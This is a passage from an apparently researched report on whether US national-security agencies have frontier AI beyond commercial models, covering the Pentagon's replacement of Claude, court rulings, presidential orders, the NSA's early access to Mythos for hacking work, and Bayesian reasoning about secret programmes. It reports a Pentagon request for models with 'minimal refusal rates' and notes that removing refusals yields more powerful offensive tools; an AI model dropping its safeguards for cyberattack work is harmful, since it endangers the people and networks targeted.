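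The agreements did not mean that all eight companies had permission to operate on classified networks. DefenseScoop could not find out which had it and which were still seeking it, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions.

Michael was blunter in September, when he told reporters that one of the Pentagon's mistakes was being "solely reliant on one model", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier, in an industry where the leader changes every month or even every week. Michael was defending the move away from Anthropic, and the Trump administration blames its predecessors for relying on single vendors, so he had reason to criticize that reliance. But his remarks fit DefenseScoop's account of how Claude had become the only one of the four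 companies' models in classified use.

The removal took about seven months. Michael said on September 10 that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of the work to other models, and that the Maven system had switched months earlier. He expected to finish by the end of the month. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays the explanation that officials had missed their end-of-August target because Claude was embedded in several systems. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said soon afterwards that the replacement had had no operational impact. Palantir runs Maven, so he had an interest in saying so.

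If Sankar is right, the Pentagon needed a frontier model but not necessarily Claude. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. He had a reason to praise the replacements, but they were also commercial products. If the government had a secret model, losing Claude would have been a good time to use it. The Pentagon might still have kept it off Maven, because contractors work on that system and could have noticed it.

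### The court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts, which disagreed. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with it. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that the Pentagon remained free to reject the company's terms and choose another supplier.

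On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on government supply chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A shutdown could cause such a failure only if the operations relied on the model, so the government's winning argument implies that the military could become dependent on a company's AI.

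Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on November 20 that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The Washington designation was therefore still in force at the start of December, although the Pentagon had already replaced Claude.

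The government may have lost some capability because of the dispute. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, asked in his half of the essay with Nguyen how the United States would benefit from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. The government evidently saw this problem too, since it let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos.

### What NSPM-11 orders

The memorandum Nguyen and Horowitz assessed is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on June 5, 2026. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, although Horowitz found more continuity than change in the policies.

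NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to work closely with AI companies and give their own staff wide access to "the most advanced frontier models" as soon as possible. The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in the best models from several vendors. Trump's stated aim was to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff can use.

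The sentence does not state who is ahead, but the remedy is to buy commercial models faster, which would do little to close the gap if government staff already had something better. This is one of the clearest official acknowledgments that the agencies lag. But the order concerns what millions of employees can use, so a few dozen people in a secret program could still have a better model.

Supporters of the secret-model theory could also cite a passage in NSPM-11 in which the president expressly allows in-house development. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source AI, but where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons, they may customize AI themselves or "develop AI technologies internally". This permission covers AI of every kind, including the narrow systems agencies have built for years, such as programs that find ships in satellite photographs.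 The passage does not order anyone to train a general-purpose frontier model or indicate that anyone has.

The research priorities also suggest that the government expects to get its models from elsewhere. Trump told the agencies to prioritize technology that makes AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, which are qualities a buyer worries about when someone else has made the product. The memorandum also directs the agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to attract technical staff, and to set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government.

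Several provisions are plainly a response to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. But an agency head may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time when national security requires it, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The exceptions can cover testing, sharing intelligence about threats, and "mission-critical applications". They allow the government to keep using a supplier that it was otherwise trying to punish.

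### Twenty minutes at home

In September 2026, a US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official paid for Claude personally, and the Pentagon was removing it at the time.

The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect a model to other software, work inside an email inbox, or let the official build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. The official did not blame the quality of the government's models. An agency can therefore have a model as good as the public's and still get less work out of it.

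This was one anonymous person's estimate, and other evidence complicates it. The Pentagon had said in May that GenAI.mil's users had already deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and military trainers were teaching sailors to build them in July. The official may have meant more capable agents than the service allowed. Another official told Vincent about using GenAI.mil for "anything I can", and had banned staff from bringing in work they had not run through AI at least once. The first official also said the Pentagon had a "vision" for catching up, so the gap may narrow.

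### The limits of the purchasing record

The American purchases show that agencies have acquired frontier models from companies. They are evidence about hosting and, in cases such as the NSA's use of Mythos, about early access. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so it doesn't count even as hosting. The contracts reveal very little about whether an agency has also trained its own frontier model or secretly adapted a company's model to do something outsiders would not expect.

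Most of the record is also what officials chose to announce. The Pentagon publicized the number of people using GenAI.mil but would not tell DefenseScoop which companies were ready to work on its secret networks. The CIA talked about Osiris but not about its suppliers. The lawsuits forced the disclosure of some details, mainly about one company and one department. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days to deal with "sensitive national security issues", and it could contain instructions about AI development that the public text leaves out.

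## The view that the secret lies in early access and classified adaptation

An agency that gets all its models from companies could still have capability that the public can't see. A company might give the agency early access to a model, remove limits that apply to ordinary customers, or train the model on classified data. There is at least some evidence for each of these, and none would require the agency to hide a giant data center.

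### Testing before release

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. In May he had scrapped a draft that would have made companies submit their models for a 90-day review. David Sacks, who had run his AI policy, helped convince him that such a long review would help Chinese competitors, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*.

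The final order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of how well a model can hack and a voluntary framework for companies to share models before release. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, lead the work. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA is also one of the most likely users of such models.

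A company may give the government a covered model up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may get the model long after those partners do. If the partners got it two months before the public, the government could have it three months before the public. But the order makes this access subject to requirements on use and confidentiality, so a company could presumably let the NSA test a model but not use it for spying.

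The order rules out any mandatory license for new models. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, pointed out that companies still have no say in whether the NSA labels a model "covered". Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that they can refuse only the next step, handing over access. The NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without access, so a refusal would probably keep the agency from getting the model before release.

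Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse, since many want government contracts and the administration has shown that it can shut off a model by other means. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. It also warns that important models could fall outside the scheme if major developers decline to take part or officials define "covered" too narrowly.

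On August 4, officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to it. Sources told Axios that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House had still not published them on September 10, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

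Later in August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, would not say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. DiMolfetta noted that Kosiba's remarks did not establish that companies had begun supplying models through the programme. He added that "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy on a government system, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. An agency with its own copy could much more easily hide its questions from the company and adapt the model in secret.

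The government already had early access to some models before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor signed the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations before deployment, including some of models that remained unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. CAISI is a civilian testing office, so this isn't evidence that intelligence agencies were using the models. The testing may have become more secretive, though. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office published his *CAISI Letter*, in which he asks the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings.

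### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the best-documented case of an intelligence agency using a model that the public could not. In April 2026, two sources told Axios that the NSA had Mythos Preview, the first version, even though the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off. According to Axios' *Scoop*, around 40 organizations had access and Anthropic had named only 12 of them. One source said the NSA was among the others. Anthropic had thus given an intelligence agency a powerful model without telling the public. But it had announced that the model existed, and the press found out about the NSA's access within weeks.

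Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorized the NSA to keep using Anthropic's model. By late May, officials were finalizing a classified contract, and they described its main terms to the New York Times in the article that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. The contract left out the "any lawful use" language that the Pentagon had demanded and would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted to use it as a template for contracts with other companies. The intelligence agencies found these limits easy to accept because the law already restricts their spying on Americans.

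Giving the NSA such a model had support in both parties. Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said it would be "insane" not to make sure that the agency had the most capable hacking tools. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the NSA to prepare Mythos for intelligence work. Small Wars Journal (2026), which summarized the report, added that nobody had confirmed whether the agency was using the model in offensive operations. Engineers on site could help connect the model to the agency's tools and data, which is the kind of adaptation outsiders would find hardest to see.

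The NSA's access was still fragile. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 (a later version) or Fable 5 (the version for the general public). Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, and parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department began to let trusted partners back in.

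By August, officials were calling the NSA's use of Mythos "experimental". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the agency was testing the American military's defenses and looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Current and former officials also described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, but the article doesn't say how well it did. One recently departed official thought giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". People who wanted the NSA to keep Mythos had a reason to talk up its value, but the administration probably believed them, since it made an exception for a company it was trying to punish.

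What the NSA has found with Mythos could remain secret for years. A flaw in a foreign network stays useful until somebody fixes it, even if the public has an equally good model by then, so a lead of a few weeks could give an agency a lasting advantage. The advantage would be smaller where the NSA's targets use common software, because most of the other organizations with Mythos were looking for flaws in their own systems and would want them fixed.

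### Models with fewer limits

Companies train their public models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with cyberattacks. The models may still be able to do what they refuse to do, so removing the refusals can give a customer a more powerful tool without anyone training a better model.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that his publication, The Intercept, had to sue to get. His companion article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A request in a contract doesn't prove that OpenAI delivered such a model, but Anthropic had already advertised fewer refusals of classified material as a feature of Claude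 Gov.

Fewer refusals are a large advantage only for some kinds of work. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in hacking, biology, AI research and some other areas. Someone with Mythos 5 could do more in those areas, but would have had little advantage in summarizing reports or planning deliveries. Agencies also share this privilege with other customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives models to vetted security specialists before the public gets them, and most of the organizations that Anthropic named as having Mythos were companies.

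### Training on secret data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review, citing a US defense official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a secure data center would hold a copy of the model and the secret data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how well the trained models performed.

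This was the first known indication that companies might train large language models directly on classified data. Their models were already working with secret data, including to analyze targets in Iran, but they could only read it. The usual technique is retrieval, which German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Software stores an agency's files in a library searchable by meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds relevant passages in the files the analyst is allowed to see and gives them to the model with the question. The model uses the passages in its answer, but its weights don't change, so it learns nothing permanently.

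Training the model on the files would change its weights, which is a problem for agencies that restrict each secret to the people who need it. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares files for retrieval systems, gave German the example of an analyst who works on Iraq. If the model had learned everything the agency knew, this analyst could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called this a "Catch-22" because a model that has learned too little can't do its job.

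An agency could avoid this by training a separate version for each small group of people with the same clearances. Such versions would be easy to keep secret, since few people would use them. They would also be cheap. Training a model takes roughly

6 × *N* × *D*

arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. Suppose an agency fine-tuned a model with a trillion weights on a billion tokens, or about three million pages. That would take 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 10²⁶ that McCandlish gave as an upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A few hundred H100s could do it in a day.

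Fine-tuning of this kind is good at teaching a model a particular job, such as using an agency's jargon and report formats, understanding a dialect that is rare on the internet, or recognizing a certain missile launcher from above. It is much worse at improving a model's general ability, most of which comes from the vast variety of material in pre-training and from large-scale training on difficult problems. A few million intelligence reports add little to either. Narrow training can even make a model worse at other tasks. Retrieval is usually better than fine-tuning for supplying facts, because a fine-tuned model may misremember them and can't show the analyst where they came from.

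The main exception is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. If a computer can check the results, as it often can in hacking or code-breaking, a model may improve far beyond what examples alone could teach it. An agency has realistic practice targets and secret methods that companies lack, so it might well produce the world's best model for one of these jobs. This would take much more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. The agency would also have to repeat the work for each new model, or a company's next release would overtake its specialized one.

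The phrase "military-tuned" also covers much more ordinary products. Vincent's September 2026 article applies it to frontier models in early use across the Pentagon. The newest were ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which were promoted as bringing "immediate productivity gains", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*. Both are on the unclassified GenAI.mil, where no sensible official would put a model trained on secrets, so their tuning must be more ordinary.

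### Models that governments have not seen

Some people think AI companies are hiding frontier AI from everyone else, including the government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, wrote in mid-2026 that the best models were available only to the staff of the companies that made them. It estimated that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best publicly available models.

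The America First Policy Institute argues that Executive Order 14409 has a loophole. The 30 days of government access count back from a planned release, so they never begin if a company intends to keep a model for its own use. The order lets companies ask whether a model "under development" is covered, but the institute finds it unclear whether the government would get to test the model at that stage. It adds that officials have no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model.

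The institute wants officials to get access to a model as soon as it outperforms its developer's best existing model. Officials could get this access by interpreting the existing framework more broadly or by making access mandatory. A weaker alternative is for companies to report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their internal models can do.

Delaney and Acharya had made a similar argument in August 2025, writing that policymakers were "flying blind" about what companies had. They pointed out that Google's engineers used a coding assistant, trained on the company's own data, that was unavailable to outsiders. Companies, too, evidently adapt models in secret. They also reported that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Musk's company xAI. At least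 one government employee therefore did have access to a company's unreleased models, though probably not because of any intelligence programme.

These writers are right that the law does not require companies to reveal their internal models. But the institute goes too far when it calls such models "entirely unknown" to the government, because CAISI has tested some of them. Officials could also have read in the press about the institute's own example, a successor to Mythos that reportedly finished training in late June. A company may also brief an agency informally, especially if the company's engineers already work there. Still, the company that trains a model always has it first, so an agency that gets its models from companies can be ahead of everyone else in general ability but can't be ahead of those companies.

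### How long a lead early access gives

| What the agency has | Likely lead over the public |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial models | None, and often a delay of days or months |
| A preview under Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days, plus the time for which only trusted partners have the model |
| A restricted model such as Mythos | About two months in general ability, perhaps four to six in hacking |
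| A company's internal models as soon as they exist | Two to six months, but there is no good evidence that any agency has this |

For most models, the agencies have no lead over the public. A Pentagon official boasted to the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but paying customers still had it first. The public got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, and federal customers got them in August.

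Mythos allows a better estimate of how long a lead special access provides. The NSA had the first version by April, and the public had Fable 5 by June 12. Fable was presumably at least as good at most things, so the NSA's lead in general ability was about two months. Its lead in hacking lasted longer because Anthropic deliberately weakened Fable's hacking ability. The public would have to wait for an open-weight model that was as good at hacking as Mythos, since nobody can enforce limits on a model that people run themselves. Epoch AI's four-month gap and American experts' estimate that China trailed by six months or less suggest a wait of four to six months. That is a rough guess, since open-weight models could be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

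The NSA shared this lead with dozens of other organizations, and by August OpenAI and other developers had models with similar hacking abilities. A preview under the executive order could put the NSA up to a month ahead of even those organizations. One to three months is a reasonable estimate of the lead in general ability when a company cooperates fully. The lead could be longer if the company withholds the model from the public for unusually long, or if agencies are quietly getting internal models as soon as training ends.

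The agency also has to start using the model before its lead ends. A month is very little time to get approvals and computing power on a classified network, and the Pentagon needed more than six months to add ChatGPT to an unclassified one. A few NSA specialists testing a model's hacking skills could start much sooner, because they don't need a system that serves a million people.

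## What purchases, official statements and silence can prove

All the agency capability documented so far came from companies. Someone who believes in a secret model can accept this and reply that contracts are only the part outsiders can see. The three views therefore first disagree about whether buying frontier AI means an agency has none of its own.

### Does buying mean lacking?

The Pentagon's behavior in 2026 is hard to explain if it had a model as good as Claude. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that defense leaders suddenly realized how indispensable Anthropic was and that they risked losing access. Even so, they fought the company in public and blacklisted it, and the NSA then needed special permission to keep using Anthropic's Mythos. An agency with an equally good model of its own could have switched to that model.

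By law, the secretary of defense reports to Congress every year on the Pentagon's special access programs, its most closely guarded projects. Hegseth, who made these decisions, would therefore probably have known about a secret Pentagon model, though perhaps not about one at the CIA. He could have pretended to need Claude in order to hide such a model, but that would have meant facing a lawsuit he might lose.

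Agencies might buy commercial models even if the government had an undisclosed frontier model, because governments divide secrets into compartments and officials learn only what their jobs require. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb after he became president. The staff who bought models for GenAI.mil would not know about a model that a few dozen people were using elsewhere, so they would place the same orders whether or not it existed.

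Agencies also buy commercial products that are worse than their own secret ones. In 2022 the NRO signed long-term contracts for images from three commercial satellite companies, although its own satellites take sharper pictures. Commercial images are unclassified, so officials can show them to allies and the public. Similarly, an agency with a secret AI model would not risk exposing it by using it for routine work such as travel forms, so it would buy a commercial model for that work.

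The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to dismiss, because hacking is central to the agency's secret work. But in 2012 the NSA subscribed to a service from Vupen, a French company that sold ways of breaking into software, while its own hackers were developing such tools too. The comparison is limited because every flaw the NSA bought was one more it could use, whereas a second general-purpose model adds less if the first is just as good.

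A secret model also couldn't have replaced Claude immediately. Scientific American quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser, saying that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Such delays could explain why a secret model didn't appear in the first few weeks, but they explain less well why ChatGPT and Grok, which also faced security reviews, were chosen.

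### A worked example

How much the purchases prove depends on how much more or less likely they would be if a secret model existed than if it didn't. If they are equally likely either way, they are not evidence. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, a paper on the mathematics of secrecy, gives the example of a coin that comes up heads 1,000 times in a row. This is strong evidence that the coin has two heads, because a fair coin would do it with a probability of only 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. But calculating the probability that the coin has two heads also requires a prior, which is a judgment of how likely that was before the tosses.

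Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let *S* mean that an agency has secretly trained a model as good as the best commercial ones, and let *E* mean that agencies buy commercial frontier models on the scale seen in 2026. Then

P(*S* given *E*) = P(*S*) × P(*E* given *S*) ÷ [P(*S*) × P(*E* given *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*E* given not *S*)]

The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose the prior for a secret model is 10%, and that agencies without one would make these purchases with a probability of 95%. Suppose also that if the buyers could use the secret model, they would have only a 20% chance of making the same purchases. The result is

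0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.023

so the probability of a secret model falls from 10% to about 2%.

Now suppose that the agency shares the model with so few people that the buyers have never heard of it. They would then buy with the same 95% probability as if it didn't exist, and the answer stays at 10%. Between these extremes, the result depends on the chance that the buyers could use the model:

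| Chance that the buyers could use the secret model | Chance of the purchases if the model exists | Probability of a secret model after seeing the purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 9.3% |
| 0% | 95% | 10% |

The purchases count heavily against a widely shared secret model, which the Pentagon would use for its everyday secret work, but hardly at all against a narrowly shared one, which a small team would keep to itself. In the 50% row, each kind starts with a probability of 5%. The purchases lower the probability of a widely shared model to about 1% and leave that of a narrowly shared one at about 5%.

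If an office knows nothing about a secret model, its tenth purchase is as uninformative as its first, so the probabilities for each contract shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. The NSA's effort to keep Mythos is stronger evidence than all of GenAI.mil because the NSA probably would know about such a model.

People with different priors can still disagree after seeing the same purchases. Someone who starts with a 50% probability that an undisclosed model exists would end at about 17% for a widely shared model, and would stay at 50% for one the buyers knew nothing about.

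### What Cameron Stanley meant

Official statements can start rumors of a secret model even when nobody is hiding anything. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* reported that the Pentagon was working to "develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools. It quoted Cameron Stanley, who ran the Pentagon's AI office, as saying the department was pursuing several large language models "into the appropriate government-owned environments". He said engineering work on them had begun.

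Some outlets took this to mean that the Pentagon was building its own models. Hüseynzadə (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon is preparing an alternative to Anthropic* that the Pentagon had started developing "local artificial intelligence systems".

But in Stanley's sentence the government owns the environments, not the models. An environment is the closed part of a network where a model runs. Getting a company's model to work in one takes substantial engineering, as the long wait for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil showed. Bloomberg's own article describes efforts to "install" a different model. eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* names OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the models the Pentagon was exploring.

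Events before and after Stanley's statement support this reading. More than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). JBizNews' *Pentagon Tests Rival AI Models In Race To Replace Anthropic* reports that trials of rival models had started in early March. Maven's users later moved to ChatGPT and Grok, and no official has named a government-built model among the replacements. An open-weight model from Nvidia or Reflection would come closest, but a company would still have trained it.

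### "Super Intelligence"

Trump's renaming of AI invites a bigger misunderstanding, because "superintelligence" in the industry usually means a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. In Executive Order 14434, signed on September 29, 2026, Trump told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for anything federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the legal definition, which covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set, and so would include a spam filter.

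The name "super intelligence" came from Trump and a social media poll, not from a discovery. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he pitched it at the United Nations and then asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order is about commercial products. It praises technologies "pioneered by American innovators", and the heads of several AI companies signed it along with Trump.

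The announcement of the office's new name included Stanley's phrase "sovereign Super Intelligence". In the industry's sense, this would mean that the government owned a machine more intelligent than any person, which would be astonishing. Under the order's definition, it could just mean software under American control. Newsroom America reported the Pentagon's assurance that the office's existing programs, requests for bids and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

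Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" will make later documents harder to interpret. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, expects the term to spread to purchasing documents and policy statements. A contract for "Super Intelligence" dated after September 2026 is probably for something that officials would have called AI a year earlier. Science adviser Michael Kratsios also has to propose a new legal definition to Congress, so the meaning could change again.

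### Silence and missing records

The staff details missing from the Super Intelligence Office's website may reflect turnover rather than secrecy. An anonymous source told Vincent that the Army colonel in charge of Maven had left that job, and suggested that several other senior posts were empty. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, told her that reorganizing was normal but that removing the information damaged trust. The office also has a public logo and an account on X, which make it an unlikely place to hide a project.

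Refusals to comment are even less informative. In the 1970s the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having records about the Glomar Explorer, a ship it had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Agencies still give this "Glomar response" to awkward requests. It protects secrets because an agency can give the same answer whether or not it has anything to hide. Since the answer is equally likely either way, an NSA refusal to say whether it had a secret model shouldn't make anyone think such a model is more or less likely to exist.

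Some members of Congress receive secret briefings, but the secretary of defense can restrict news of the most sensitive programs to the leaders of a few committees, so most members who write AI bills wouldn't know about them. In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill on companies that sell frontier AI to the Pentagon. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), large contractors would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and report a theft within 72 hours. The bill treats frontier AI as something the Pentagon buys, which is weak evidence against a secret model because a senator who knew of one could not mention it in a public bill.

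Federal agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). But the 2020 executive order that created the inventories excluded AI in defense and national security systems, so a secret NSA model would not appear in them even if every agency reported everything required.

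Agencies decide for themselves what to report, and most of the 2025 entries omit details about who developed the tool. Among the entries that include them, contractors were involved in about 63% of all projects and 72% of those in full use. Brookings suggests two possible reasons for the difference: agencies may struggle to expand what they build themselves, or newer projects may rely more on in-house staff because agencies now have more of them. The first reason would fit the view that the government depends on companies, but these are mostly civilian tools, so the figures are weak evidence about the NSA.

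### Leaks

Leaks can reveal what agencies choose not to publish. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists the intelligence agencies' "black budget", a detailed breakdown of their funding. The Washington Post published parts of it, including a passage about investment in "groundbreaking" code-breaking.

Other documents from Snowden describe two secret NSA projects in which the agency apparently had no lead over outside researchers in the underlying technology. One was a research program, costing about $80 million, whose goals included a quantum computer that could break common forms of encryption. The Post found no sign that the NSA was closer to building one than civilian laboratories were. The other, SKYNET, searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like terrorist couriers. It used a random forest, a machine-learning method that an academic had published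 in 2001.

These documents are too old to settle anything about modern language models, since Snowden left the NSA four years before Google researchers published the design they are based on. The 2026 press reports are more relevant. Officials told journalists which Anthropic model the NSA was using, what its classified contract would forbid and which chips it lacked. Officials willing to reveal this much might also have revealed that the agency had a better model of its own, if it did. But they may not have known, or may have been less willing to discuss a more closely guarded program.

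Researchers who study how countries could check on each other's AI projects also rely on such human sources. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to become more confident that nobody is developing AI in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that whistleblower programs could complement physical methods of finding hidden data centers. Neither paper treats the absence of a leak as proof that nothing is hidden.

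The absence of a leak means more for a large project than for a small one. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people all keep it for *t* years is then

0.999^(*n* × *t*)

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in any year, the chance that nobody leaks it over three years is about 86% for 50 people and about 0.2% for 2,000. The real chance of leaking varies a great deal, and contractors on the Corona spy satellite program kept quiet for decades. Still, the lack of leaks, like the purchases, makes a small secret team more plausible than a large one.

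### What experts have forecast

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contains the figure that people are most likely to misquote as an expert estimate. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in the workshop. Between them, the experts had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

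The organizers asked about a future AI system that would make leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms. Participants had to assume that someone in the United States would develop such a system first, by the end of 2035. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build it. The average estimate was 34%, with an average range of uncertainty from 11% to 61%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%.

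A project counted as government-led if the government decided when training would start and stop and also got the finished model. The 34% breaks down as follows:

| Type of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| The government leads a group of laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project midway | 4% |
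| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

Only the 4% for a government laboratory resembles the popular idea of an agency building its own model, and it includes civilian laboratories such as those of the Energy Department. Participants also gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project if it was government-led. Multiplying this by the 34% chance of a government-led project gives about a 16% chance of military or intelligence control, but most of that 16% covers projects involving private companies.

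The workshop's forecast was about whether a government project would be the first to build a much more powerful model, not whether an agency already had a secret one. An openly announced national project would have counted, but a finished model that the government acquired from a company would not. The forecast can't supply the prior for the worked example either. Secretly matching the best commercial model in 2026 is easier than being the first to build a much more powerful one, but an agency would have had up to a decade less to do it.

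## Whether budgets could hide a frontier AI programme

A small secret project might leave no trace in contracts, official statements or leaks, but a large one would need a lot of money, most of it from Congress. The US government publishes enough about its defense and intelligence spending to set rough limits on what a secret AI programme could cost.

### What the government publishes

The Pentagon publishes most of its yearly request to Congress as budget lines, each with a name and an amount. For example, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), which covers the year that began on October 1, 2026, lists a Navy request of $1.8 billion for 685 Tomahawk missiles.

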